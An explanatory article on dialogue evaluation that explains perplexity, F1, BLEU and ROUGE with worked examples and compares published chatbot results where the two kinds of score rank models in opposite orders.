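# Why perplexity and overlap scores (F1, BLEU, ROUGE) can disagree about open-domain chatbots

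## What perplexity and overlap scores measure in a chatbot test

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses on any subject its user brings up. It has no set task to complete, unlike a program that sells train tickets. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, trace such programs back to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in the mid-1960s by rephrasing what people typed. Many of its successors in the 2010s were neural networks that learned to reply from large collections of recorded human conversation.

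Open-domain chatbots are hard to evaluate because small talk has no clear measure of success, such as the number of completed sales for a ticket-selling system. People can converse with a chatbot and rate it, but this is slow and expensive, and Serban and colleagues point out that nobody can run a user study for every combination of settings tried during development. Researchers therefore rely on automatic scores, commonly perplexity and overlap scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what a person actually said next. Overlap scores, chiefly F1, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words the model's own reply shares with what that person said. The two kinds of score sometimes rank the same models differently, even though both use the same human sentence as their standard, partly because they compute different things.

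### The test item and the datasets

To build a test, researchers take human conversations that the model was not trained on and cut them at a turn. Everything before the cut is the history, which the model receives as input, and the human turn just after it is the reference reply. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) includes a sample conversation in which one speaker asks how old the other's children are, and the other answers that there are four, aged from 10 to 21. In a test item made from this exchange, the history ends with the question, and the answer is the reference reply. The next item from the same conversation has the human answer in its history, whatever the model would have said at that point, so the model's own replies never change the course of the conversation.

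*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) describes a metric in general as a function that takes a context, a model's response and a human reference and returns a number. F1, BLEU and ROUGE use only the response and the reference, so a reply would keep its score if the conversation before it had been about something else. Perplexity uses the context, the reference and the model's probabilities, and needs no response. Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on collections of replies that people had already rated. They could compute BLEU from the text alone, but they had to leave out perplexity because they had no access to the models that had written the replies.

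Six datasets recur in the published comparisons. The descriptions and figures below come from *The Dialogue Dodecathlon* (Shuster, Ju and colleagues, 2019), which combines twelve English dialogue tasks into one benchmark.

| Dataset | What it contains | Test replies | Mean reply length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat / ConvAI2 | Paid strangers play characters from short written profiles and get to know each other; ConvAI2 is the version for a 2018 competition | 6,634 | 11.9 |
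| Wizard of Wikipedia | Two people discuss a topic, and one of them draws on Wikipedia passages | 3,865 | 21.6 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | One person describes an emotional situation and the other listens and responds | 5,257 | 15.2 |
| DailyDialog | Conversations about everyday life, from holidays to money | 7,740 | 14.6 |
| Twitter | Public exchanges on the social network | 10,405 | 15.7 |
| ELI5 | Long answers to questions on a Reddit forum, with retrieved documents as support | 24,560 | 130.6 |

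Unlike the other datasets, ELI5 has only a question and an answer in each item, and its answers are about eleven times as long as the replies in ConvAI2.

### Tokens, dictionaries and decoding

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software cuts a text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The dictionary, also called the vocabulary or tokenizer, is the fixed list of tokens that a model can predict, together with the rule for cutting text into them. Dictionaries differ widely between models. Olabiyi, Khazane and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-turn Dialogue Response Generation in an Adversarial Learning Framework*, kept the 50,000 most frequent words in their data and replaced all remaining words with a single "unknown" symbol. Shuster and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer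 ones; 30,000 merges gave them a dictionary of 54,940 tokens. A byte-pair dictionary might hold "labrador" as one token or cut it into two or three, and this choice affects perplexity because perplexity is an average per token.

A generative model uses the conversation history and the reply so far to assign a probability to every token in its dictionary. Several decoding methods can turn these probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token at each step until the model produces an end marker. Beam search keeps several unfinished replies at once, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable ones. The number it keeps is the beam size.

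Greedy decoding and beam search can choose different replies. Suppose a reply can begin with "i" (probability 0.6) or "we" (0.4), and the most likely next token has probability 0.3 after "i" but 0.9 after "we". Greedy decoding picks "i" and produces a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search with a beam of two keeps both openings and finds the more likely sequence, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

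Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer the same question differently on each run. A popular variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value *p*. Shuster and colleagues tried greedy choice, beam search and nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.3, along with a rule that blocks repeated three-token sequences, but they needed none of these to compute perplexity.

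### Perplexity

Write *h* for the history and w₁, w₂, …, w_N for the tokens of the reference reply. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | h, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p(wᵢ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after the history and the tokens before it. Lower is better. For a whole test set, researchers add up the log-probabilities of every token in every reference reply and divide by the total number of tokens, so a long reply weighs more than a short one.

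The preceding tokens in the formula are always the human's. This is called teacher forcing, a training method that Olabiyi and colleagues credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. While a model learns to predict the fifth word of a reply, it receives the four words the person wrote, even where it would have chosen differently. Perplexity tests work the same way. A model that would have gotten the second word wrong still receives the person's second word before predicting the third, so it never writes a reply of its own.

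Suppose that the reference reply is "i have two dogs at home", that each word is one token, and that a model gives the six words the probabilities in this table. (Real models usually predict an end marker as well, which the example leaves out.)

| Tokens before it | Token to predict | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| history only | i | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| i | have | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| i have | two | 0.05 | 3.00 |
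| i have two | dogs | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| i have two dogs | at | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| i have two dogs at | home | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to about 9.90. Dividing by six gives 1.65, and the exponential of 1.65 is the perplexity, about 5.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 5.2 equally likely tokens. Because of the logarithm, a very low probability for a single token can raise the perplexity considerably. If the model had given "two" a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, with everything else unchanged, the perplexity would have risen from 5.2 to about 7.6. A probability of zero for any token would make it infinite.

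Roller's *Understanding and adding metrics* shows the same arithmetic in real output from ParlAI, Facebook's software platform for training and testing dialogue models. The example evaluates BlenderBot 90M, a small Facebook chatbot, on 8,069 DailyDialog replies. The average negative log-probability, listed as "loss", is 2.979. The perplexity on the same printout is 19.67, which is the exponential of the loss.

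In the ConvAI2 paper, Dinan and colleagues give the formula for perplexity as (1/m) Σ log p(wᵢ), leaving out the minus sign and the exponential. On the "two dogs" example this version gives −1.65, and a better model would score higher. It must be a mistake in the write-up, because the average logarithm of a probability can't be above zero, and the perplexities in the competition's results run from 16.28 to 66.47. Perplexity is calculated on the human's text and doesn't directly measure how fluently the chatbot writes, so the paper's description of it as "a metric of text fluency" can mislead.

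### F1, BLEU and ROUGE

Unlike perplexity, overlap scores require decoding a complete reply, which the software then compares with the reference reply. For example, four of the six words in the reply "i have a cat at home" (i, have, at, home) also occur in the reference "i have two dogs at home".

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. F1 is their harmonic mean:

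F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are both 4/6 in the example, so F1 is 0.67. The ConvAI2 definition does not specify how to count repeated words. The usual code matches each occurrence only once, so the reply "home home home" has a precision of one third if the reference contains "home" once. Word order does not affect F1.

BLEU does take account of order, by way of word sequences. For each length n from one to four, let Pₙ be the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, again with repeats limited to the number in the reference. Then

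BLEU-4 = b × exp( ¼ × (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + ln P₃ + ln P₄) )

which is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a length penalty b. The penalty is there because precision alone favours very short output. It equals 1 when the reply is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − R/C) when it is shorter, with R the length of the reference and C the length of the reply. For "i have a cat at home" the penalty is 1, P₁ is 4/6, and P₂ is 2/5 (the pairs "i have" and "at home" match). But no three-word sequence matches, so P₃ is zero, and a geometric mean with a zero in it is zero. BLEU-2, which stops at pairs, would be 0.52.

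Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, note that modern versions of BLEU add smoothing for this reason when they score single sentences. Smoothing replaces the zeros with a small positive value. They also note that researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole corpus. This pools the matches from all replies before the division, so one reply without a matching triple does not reduce the total to zero.

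ROUGE is a family. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined ROUGE-N as recall over n-word sequences:

ROUGE-N = matching n-word sequences / all n-word sequences in the reference

ROUGE-1 therefore counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs; the cat reply gets 4/6 and 2/5. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. With L for its length, recall is L divided by the length of the reference and precision is L divided by the length of the reply. ROUGE-L is a weighted mean of the two:

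ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean. For the summarisation contests run by the US standards agency NIST, Lin set β so high that only recall counted. In the running example, the longest common subsequence is "i have at home", four words long, so ROUGE-L is 0.67 under either setting.

Lin gives an example in which matching word pairs and matching subsequences produce different results. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with it. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5, a small difference for two sentences that reverse who killed whom.

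The next table shows how four replies score against the reference "i have two dogs at home". The scores use β = 1 for ROUGE-L and no smoothing, and the only change to the text was removing punctuation.

| Reply | F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i have a cat at home | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| i have two dogs | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| home at dogs two have i | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
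| yes, one labrador | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every word sequence in the second row's reply also appears in the reference, so BLEU-4 is below 1 only because of the length penalty, exp(1 − 6/4) = 0.61. The third row is the reference backwards, so it gets a perfect F1 score but a BLEU-4 score of zero. The last reply would be a sensible answer to a question about pets, but it scores zero on every overlap measure because it shares no words with the human reply. This can happen whenever several replies would be suitable. None of the four replies affects the perplexity of 5.2, which is calculated from the model and the human sentence.

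### Cleaning the text, and differences between programs

The software normalises both texts before counting words, and small choices in how it does this change the score. A copy of ParlAI's F1 code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, converts text to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces, and deletes "a", "an" and "the". The reply "i have a cat at home" therefore shrinks to five words. Precision rises to 4/5, recall stays at 4/6, and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.73. Because the code treats apostrophes as punctuation, "don't" becomes two words, "don" and "t".

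Roller describes ParlAI's F1 and BLEU-4 as scores "under a standardized (model-independent) tokenizer", which means that the software splits text into words the same way whichever model wrote it. ParlAI computes BLEU with the Python library NLTK and ROUGE with the package py-rouge, while VizSeq, another Facebook toolkit, computes BLEU with sacreBLEU. Two papers that both report "BLEU" may therefore have used different code, smoothing and cleaning. Scores with similar definitions can also differ within one program. F1 and ROUGE-1 both count single shared words, yet the ParlAI documentation lists an F1 of 0.116 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.099 for the same set of replies. A recall-only formula or different handling of the text would produce such a gap. Many papers also multiply scores by 100, so an F1 of 21.7 means 0.217.

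### How dialogue research came by these scores

None of the four scores was first developed for dialogue. Perplexity comes from language modelling, the task of predicting text, where it was long the standard way to compare models. Serban and colleagues date its use for dialogue to work from 2013 onwards. They find it appealing because a conversation can continue in many ways, and a model can spread its probability over a range of replies while still giving a fair share to the one the person chose. They also mention a variant that excludes very common words, punctuation and end markers to focus on content.

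BLEU was introduced in 2002 to score machine translation, and dialogue researchers adopted it along with translation software. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media* (2011), Ritter, Cherry and Dolan trained a statistical translation system on pairs of Twitter posts and replies, treating each reply as a translation of the post. They found this harder than real translation, partly because of "the wider range of possible responses". According to Liu and colleagues, the system did better than retrieval-based systems on both BLEU and human evaluation, which must have made the score seem usable for dialogue. BLEU's inventors had designed it for several reference translations per sentence, but later users relaxed this condition. In 2015, Sordoni and colleagues still enlarged their reference set by retrieving 15 further replies from elsewhere in their corpus, but a paper by Li and colleagues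 from the same year used a single reference, and this became common.

ROUGE was developed for automatic summarisation two years after BLEU, to reduce the labour of grading summaries by hand. Lin cites an estimate that even simple manual grading at one of the large summarisation contests would take more than 3,000 hours.

Question answering uses a similar word-level F1. For *SQuAD*, a large test of reading comprehension, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) treated the predicted and true answers as unordered bags of tokens, ignored punctuation and articles, and took the best F1 over all the human answers to a question. They measured human performance on questions with at least three answers each. Such answers are short and leave little room for variety, and a second person's answer reached an F1 of 86.8% against the others. The dialogue code still reflects this use. Its cleaning function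 is named "normalize_answer", and it takes the maximum F1 over the references when a dataset has several.

Two projects then used both kinds of score. The 2018 ConvAI2 competition ranked its entrants on perplexity, F1 and how often they picked the true reply out of twenty candidates. A year later, Shuster and colleagues used perplexity, F1, BLEU and ROUGE-1, -2 and -L for all twelve of their tasks.

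### Systems without a perplexity

Perplexity can be computed only for a model that assigns probabilities to the tokens of any reply a person might give. Retrieval systems do not do this. They score how well each of a set of ready-made replies fits the conversation history and return the best one. These relevance scores rank the stored replies but do not cover any other sentence. Serban and colleagues describe a hybrid that also has no perplexity, in which a translation system proposes a fixed number of replies and a neural network picks one. Both parts are probabilistic, but the combined system does not define a probability for every possible reply.

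Any system that produces text can be given an overlap score. Roller demonstrates this with a dummy that answers "how may i help you ?" to everything in DailyDialog. The dummy has no perplexity, but its F1 is 0.116, not far below BlenderBot's 0.135. Its BLEU-4 is higher than BlenderBot's, at 0.0026 against 0.0021, so overlap scores can disagree with each other as well as with perplexity.

In the ConvAI2 results, 11 of the 23 entrants have no perplexity score, and neither does the organisers' retrieval baseline, which has an F1 of 11.9. A rank reversal, where one model has the better perplexity and the other has the better overlap score, can occur only when both models assign probabilities to the human reply.

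## Published results where the two kinds of score rank models differently

Three papers from 2019 report both perplexity and an overlap score for several models on the same task. In each paper, the two scores rank some pairs of models in opposite orders and other pairs in the same order. Newer tables show the same mix. All overlap scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

### The ConvAI2 leaderboard

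The test set of the original Persona-Chat data was already public, so the organisers of the 2018 ConvAI2 competition paid crowdworkers to hold 1,015 new conversations, playing 100 new characters, and kept these hidden. Teams submitted their code, at most once a month, and the organisers ran it and scored every system against the same human replies, which no team had seen.

Eleven entrants and two of the organisers' baselines have both a perplexity and an F1 score. The table lists these 13 systems from best to worst perplexity and ranks them only against each other. The figures are from Dinan and colleagues.

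| System | Perplexity | F1 | Rank on perplexity | Rank on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 19.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | 16.01 | 2 | 9 |
| Sequence-to-sequence baseline | 29.8 | 16.18 | 3 | 8 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 16.91 | 4 | 3 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | 18.39 | 5 | 2 |
| 1st-contact | 31.98 | 16.42 | 6 | 6 |
| Pinta | 32.49 | 16.39 | 7 | 7 |
| Sonic | 33.46 | 16.67 | 8 | 5 |
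| NEUROBOTICS | 35.47 | 16.68 | 9 | 4 |
| Tensorborne | 38.24 | 15.94 | 10 | 10 |
| Team Dialog 6 | 40.35 | 7.27 | 11 | 13 |
| Language model baseline | 46.0 | 15.02 | 12 | 11 |
| IamNotAdele | 66.47 | 13.09 | 13 | 12 |

Hugging Face leads on both scores. Its perplexity is little more than half that of the runner-up, and its F1 is 1.1 points above the next best. The clearest rank reversal near the top is between Happy Minions and ADAPT Centre. Happy Minions has the better perplexity, 29.01 against 31.4, but its F1 is 2.38 points lower.

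The competition's organisers sorted the teams by their best rank on any one of three scores and invited the top seven to the human evaluation. ADAPT Centre was second on F1, Happy Minions second on perplexity, and High Five second at picking the true reply out of twenty candidates, so these three teams took second to fourth place. If the organisers had used F1 alone, Happy Minions would have come tenth among the entrants and missed the human evaluation.

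A larger reversal appears near the bottom of the table. Team Dialog 6 has a perplexity of 40.35, better than the language model baseline (46.0) and much better than IamNotAdele (66.47), but its F1 of 7.27 is roughly half of theirs.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, summarises how far two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n systems, and d for the difference between a system's two ranks,

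ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank differences for the 13 systems add up to 124, so ρ = 1 − 744/2184 = 0.66. This figure and the other correlations and pair counts below are new calculations from the leaderboard, not results that Dinan and colleagues published.

Almost all of the 0.66 correlation comes from the extremes. On this leaderboard, perplexity and F1 agree about which systems are very good or very bad, but hardly at all about the order of those in between. Nine of the systems have perplexities between 29 and 39. If these nine are ranked from 1 to 9 on each score, the squared differences between their ranks add up to 118, which gives ρ = 1 − 708/720 = 0.02. They form 36 pairs, and the two scores rank 19 of these in opposite orders, about as many as two unrelated rankings would produce. The other 42 pairs each include at least one of the four outlying systems, and only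 two of them are reversed, both involving Team Dialog 6.

With only nine systems, removing one can change ρ a lot. Without Tensorborne, which is last on both scores, it drops from 0.02 to −0.40. Many of the F1 gaps are also tiny. Eight of the nine systems score between 15.94 and 16.91, and NEUROBOTICS is ahead of Sonic by 0.01. The leaderboard has no error margins, and chance may have decided some of these places. Chance is less likely to explain ADAPT Centre's F1 lead over Happy Minions, which is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest of those eight scores.

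The organisers also found that a program that always replies "i am you to do and your is like", a string of frequent words, would beat every entrant on F1. It scores 19.6 on the hidden test set, just above Hugging Face. The program has no perplexity score, so this result is not a rank reversal.

### Five models on ELI5

For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and used the answer with the most votes as the reference reply. They also gathered 100 web pages for each question and combined the passages most similar to the question into a support document averaging 858 words.

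Fan and colleagues trained two kinds of model on this material, each with and without the support document. A language model treats the question and the answer as one running text and learns to continue it. A sequence-to-sequence model has one part that processes the input and another that generates the answer. They also trained a fifth, multi-task model, a sequence-to-sequence network with language modelling and filling in masked words as extra training tasks on the same data. They report ROUGE as an F-score.

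| Model | Perplexity | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task sequence-to-sequence | 32.7 | 28.9 | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Language model, question and document | 33.9 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 20.5 |
| Language model, question only | 42.2 | 27.8 | 4.7 | 23.1 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, question only | 52.9 | 28.3 | 5.1 | 22.7 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, question and document | 55.1 | 28.3 | 5.1 | 22.8 |

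The multi-task model has the best perplexity and the best ROUGE-1. Among the other four models, the ROUGE-1 ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the perplexity ranking. For example, the language model with the document has a far better perplexity than the sequence-to-sequence model with the same input (33.9 against 55.1), but a worse ROUGE-1 (26.4 against 28.3). Of the ten pairs of models in the table, the two scores agree on the four that include the multi-task model and disagree on five. In the remaining pair, the two plain sequence-to-sequence models tie on ROUGE-1.

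One of the five reversals is between two versions of the same kind of model. When Fan and colleagues gave the language model the support document, its perplexity improved from 42.2 to 33.9, but its ROUGE-1 fell from 27.8 to 26.4 and its ROUGE-L from 23.1 to 20.5. Giving the sequence-to-sequence model the document made its perplexity slightly worse and changed its ROUGE scores by at most 0.1.

The ROUGE scores of these systems fall in a narrow range, which makes the gaps look small next to the perplexity gaps. A baseline that returns the answer to the most similar training question, even if that question is about something else, has a ROUGE-1 of 16.7. A trained system that copies sentences from the support document reaches 23.5. The 1.9 points between the two models with the document are therefore a substantial part of the range in which these systems differ.

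ROUGE-L ranks the models somewhat differently from ROUGE-1. On ROUGE-L, the language model that sees only the question ties for first with the multi-task model and is ahead of both plain sequence-to-sequence models. Perplexity also ranks it above those two models, but ROUGE-1 ranks it below them. The language model with the document is last on all three versions of ROUGE.

Fan and colleagues ran two further tests, which again ranked the models differently. In the first, the model receives the part of the human answer that comes before a noun, verb or adjective and has to guess that word. The language model that sees only the question gets 31.0% of the nouns right, and its sequence-to-sequence counterpart gets 21.7%. In the second test, the model receives the first 80% of the human answer and writes an ending, which ROUGE-1 compares with the human ending. The sequence-to-sequence model scores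 higher on this test, with 33.6 against the language model's 26.5.

### Two models on twelve tasks

Shuster and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, scoring two systems on all twelve tasks of the Dialogue Dodecathlon. The first is their multi-task model, a single chatbot trained on Reddit discussions and then on all twelve tasks together. For the second, they fine-tuned that model, training it further on each task separately to produce a specialist for each. Both systems use the same dictionary.

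Each cell in the table gives the fine-tuned model's test score first and the multi-task model's second. A dagger marks scores that rank the two models in the opposite order from perplexity. Six of the tasks are new here. Cornell Movie consists of film dialogue, LIGHT of talk between characters in a text adventure game, Ubuntu of technical support conversations, and Reddit of forum comments. Image Chat and IGC are conversations about pictures.

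| Task | Perplexity | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 11.1 / 10.8 | 6.6 / 5.5 † | 37.0 / 39.4 | 11.6 / 12.5 | 31.8 / 33.7 | 21.6 / 21.7 |
| DailyDialog | 10.4 / 12.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 35.6 / 33.9 | 10.0 / 8.7 | 30.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 16.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 8.3 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 21.0 | 55.3 / 53.2 | 28.4 / 28.0 | 44.9 / 45.4 † | 38.4 / 38.4 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.4 / 11.5 | 3.5 / 3.7 † | 38.0 / 37.2 | 9.5 / 8.9 | 32.3 / 31.4 | 19.5 / 19.3 |
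| Cornell Movie | 20.2 / 22.2 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 29.5 / 29.1 | 6.7 / 6.5 | 25.7 / 25.6 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| LIGHT | 18.9 / 19.3 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 30.8 / 30.5 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 24.8 / 24.6 | 16.2 / 16.1 |
| ELI5 | 21.0 / 24.9 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 38.6 / 35.2 | 7.2 / 6.3 | 22.1 / 20.5 | 23.1 / 21.3 |
| Ubuntu | 17.1 / 23.1 | 2.5 / 3.7 † | 27.0 / 26.0 | 5.0 / 4.3 | 22.8 / 22.0 | 12.7 / 12.1 |
| Twitter | 30.7 / 38.2 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 16.5 / 19.4 † | 3.3 / 3.3 | 14.3 / 16.5 † | 9.9 / 9.8 |
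| Reddit | 25.6 / 27.8 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 24.1 / 23.4 | 4.5 / 4.2 | 18.7 / 18.1 | 13.6 / 13.5 |
| Image Chat | 18.8 / 22.3 | 2.4 / 2.1 | 30.1 / 28.4 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 26.0 / 24.6 | 13.0 / 12.9 |
| IGC | 11.9 / 12.0 | 8.6 / 8.0 | 65.0 / 61.3 | 34.1 / 28.3 | 60.5 / 56.8 | 38.4 / 41.4 † |

Across five overlap scores and twelve tasks, the model with the better perplexity also has the better overlap score in 51 of 60 comparisons. Of the other nine, seven are reversals and two are ties. On six tasks, all five overlap scores agree with perplexity. The reversals are not visible in the averages over the twelve tasks, where the fine-tuned model is better on perplexity and on every overlap score.

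Some of the seven reversals are too small to be good evidence. Two of them disappear in the scores that Shuster and colleagues published for the validation set, a separate part of the data that they used while developing the models. In that set, the fine-tuned model has slightly better perplexity on ConvAI2 and slightly better BLEU-4 on Empathetic Dialogues. The other five reversals recur, but on Wizard of Wikipedia and IGC the two models' perplexities differ by no more than 0.2 in either set. The three solid cases are BLEU-4 on Ubuntu, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on Twitter.

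Twitter is also the clearest case of perplexity differing while F1 stays almost the same. The multi-task model's perplexity of 38.2 is almost a quarter higher than the fine-tuned model's 30.7, yet their F1 scores are 9.8 and 9.9. On DailyDialog the relative difference in perplexity is smaller, 12.0 against 10.4, but the F1 scores differ by two points, so a given difference in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in F1, even for the same two models.

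Whether the Twitter results count as a reversal depends on the overlap score. The fine-tuned model scores higher on BLEU-4 and slightly higher on F1, the two models tie on ROUGE-2, and the multi-task model scores 2.9 points higher on ROUGE-1. A paper that reported only perplexity and F1 would therefore show little difference in F1, but with ROUGE-1 in place of F1, the two scores would clearly rank the models differently.

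IGC shows the opposite of the Twitter pattern. The perplexities are almost equal, at 11.9 and 12.0, while F1 differs by 3.0 points. On the validation set, the F1 gap is only 0.2 points, so the size of the difference is less reliable than on Twitter.

Shuster and colleagues also compared their two models with the best earlier results. Five tasks had earlier results for both perplexity and an overlap score, and on four of them both new models do better on both scores. The exception is ELI5, where the earlier result came from BART, a general-purpose text generator that Facebook researchers released in 2019. The fine-tuned model beats BART on both scores, with a perplexity of 21.0 and an average ROUGE of 22.6. The multi-task model has a slightly worse perplexity than BART (24.9 against 24.2) but a slightly better average ROUGE (20.7 against 20.4). Shuster and colleagues write that the multi-task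 model "outperforms all available existing results", but on ELI5 this is true only of ROUGE. They caution that earlier perplexities may have been calculated with a different dictionary.

### Tables from 2023 to 2026

The largest reversals appear in a table of Wizard of Wikipedia results. *GE-Blender* (Lian, Tang and Wang, 2023) compares seven systems. Four are variants of Facebook's BlenderBot, and the other three select a Wikipedia passage and then generate a reply from it. Half of the test set covers topics that also occur in the training data ("seen"), and the other half covers new topics ("unseen"). The table lists some systems twice, once with retrieved Wikipedia text in their input at test time and once without.

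| System | Wikipedia text in input | Perplexity, seen | F1, seen | Perplexity, unseen | F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Blender | yes | 13.8 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| KE-Blender | yes | 14.64 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| GE-Blender | yes | 14.9 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| SKT + GPT-2 | yes | 17.6 | 20.3 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| KnowledGPT | yes | 19.2 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| SKT + PIPM + KDBTS | yes | 42.7 | 19.9 | 65.7 | 17.6 |
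| GE-Blender | no | 16.5 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| KE-Blender | no | 16.8 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| Blender, fine-tuned only | no | 17.3 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 15.1 |
| KG-Blender | no | 18.6 | 15.5 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

On both seen and unseen topics, perplexity and F1 rank the three Blender variants that receive Wikipedia text in the same order. They also rank the four variants without that text in the same order, apart from one tie on F1.

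On seen topics, all three Blender variants that receive Wikipedia text have better perplexity but worse F1 than all three outside systems, so the two scores rank all nine pairs in opposite orders. KnowledGPT has the best F1 in the table, 22.0, with a perplexity of 19.2, while KG-Blender has the best perplexity, 13.8, with an F1 of 18.4. SKT + PIPM + KDBTS has more than three times KG-Blender's perplexity but scores 1.5 points higher on F1. The pattern on ConvAI2, where a model with much better perplexity nearly always had better F1 too, is therefore not general. On unseen topics, among the fifteen pairs of systems that receive Wikipedia text, the two scores rank seven pairs in opposite orders and seven in the same order, with one tie.

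Researchers still report both kinds of score. *MoCoRP* (Lee, Choi and Lee, 2025), which presents a method for keeping a chatbot consistent with its assigned character, reports perplexity, F1, BLEU and ROUGE on ConvAI2. *Score Before You Speak* (2025) groups perplexity and BLEU together as measures of "faithfulness to the original responses", although the results above show that one can improve while the other worsens.

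Meng and Chen (2026), in *PsyAgent*, trained small open models to express a given personality, and scored four models with and without their method on the ConvAI2 validation set. Perplexity, F1 and BLEU-4 rank the eight versions in almost the same order. Perplexity and F1 disagree about only one pair. Qwen3-4B without the method has the better perplexity (29.40 against 30.90), while Llama-3.2-3B with the method has the better F1 (15.6 against 15.2). A difference of 0.4 points in F1 between models from different companies is weak evidence that the two scores really conflict.

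*Language Portability Strategies for Open-domain Dialogue with Pre-trained Language Models* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2024) includes a table that may show a disagreement, but its BLEU scores are hard to interpret. On English Persona-Chat, it lists a model called XNLG with a perplexity of 54.74 and a BLEU of 2.25, and the paper's own model, based on BLOOM, with 13.01 and 0.22. If the BLEU scores are on the same scale, the BLOOM model has the better perplexity and XNLG has the better BLEU. But the XNLG figures were copied from an earlier paper, and the scales may differ. If 0.22 is a fraction of 1, it corresponds to 22 on the usual scale, and the BLOOM model is better on both scores. Both readings are doubtful, because 0.22 is very low and 22 very high compared with the Dodecathlon models' BLEU-4 scores of 5.5 and 6.6 on the related ConvAI2 data.

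The other table concerns simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, report perplexity on real human turns alongside "Self-BLEU" and "Self-ROUGE-L". Self-BLEU compares several generated replies to the same conversation with one another to measure how varied they are, and a lower value is better. On Reddit conversations, for instance, the basic version of Qwen2.5-14B has a perplexity of 12.9 and a Self-BLEU of 0.011, while the version trained to act as an assistant has 32.2 and 0.202. Self-BLEU doesn't use human replies, so it is not an overlap score in the sense used here and cannot produce a rank reversal between perplexity and overlap.

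### The cases sorted by outcome

In each row of the table below, the model with the better perplexity comes first, and the figures are in the same order as the names. In a full reversal, the second model has the better overlap score.

| Outcome | Models compared | Perplexity | Overlap score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | ConvAI2: Happy Minions, ADAPT Centre | 29.01, 31.4 | F1 16.01, 18.39 | Dinan and colleagues |
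| Full reversal | ConvAI2: Team Dialog 6, language model baseline | 40.35, 46.0 | F1 7.27, 15.02 | Dinan and colleagues |
| Full reversal | ELI5, with document: language model, sequence-to-sequence | 33.9, 55.1 | ROUGE-1 26.4, 28.3 | Fan and colleagues |
| Full reversal | ELI5 language model: with document, without | 33.9, 42.2 | ROUGE-1 26.4, 27.8 | Fan and colleagues |
| Full reversal | Twitter: fine-tuned, multi-task | 30.7, 38.2 | ROUGE-1 16.5, 19.4 | Shuster and colleagues |
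| Full reversal | Ubuntu: fine-tuned, multi-task | 17.1, 23.1 | BLEU-4 2.5, 3.7 | Shuster and colleagues |
| Full reversal | Wizard of Wikipedia, seen topics: KG-Blender, KnowledGPT | 13.8, 19.2 | F1 18.4, 22.0 | Lian and colleagues |
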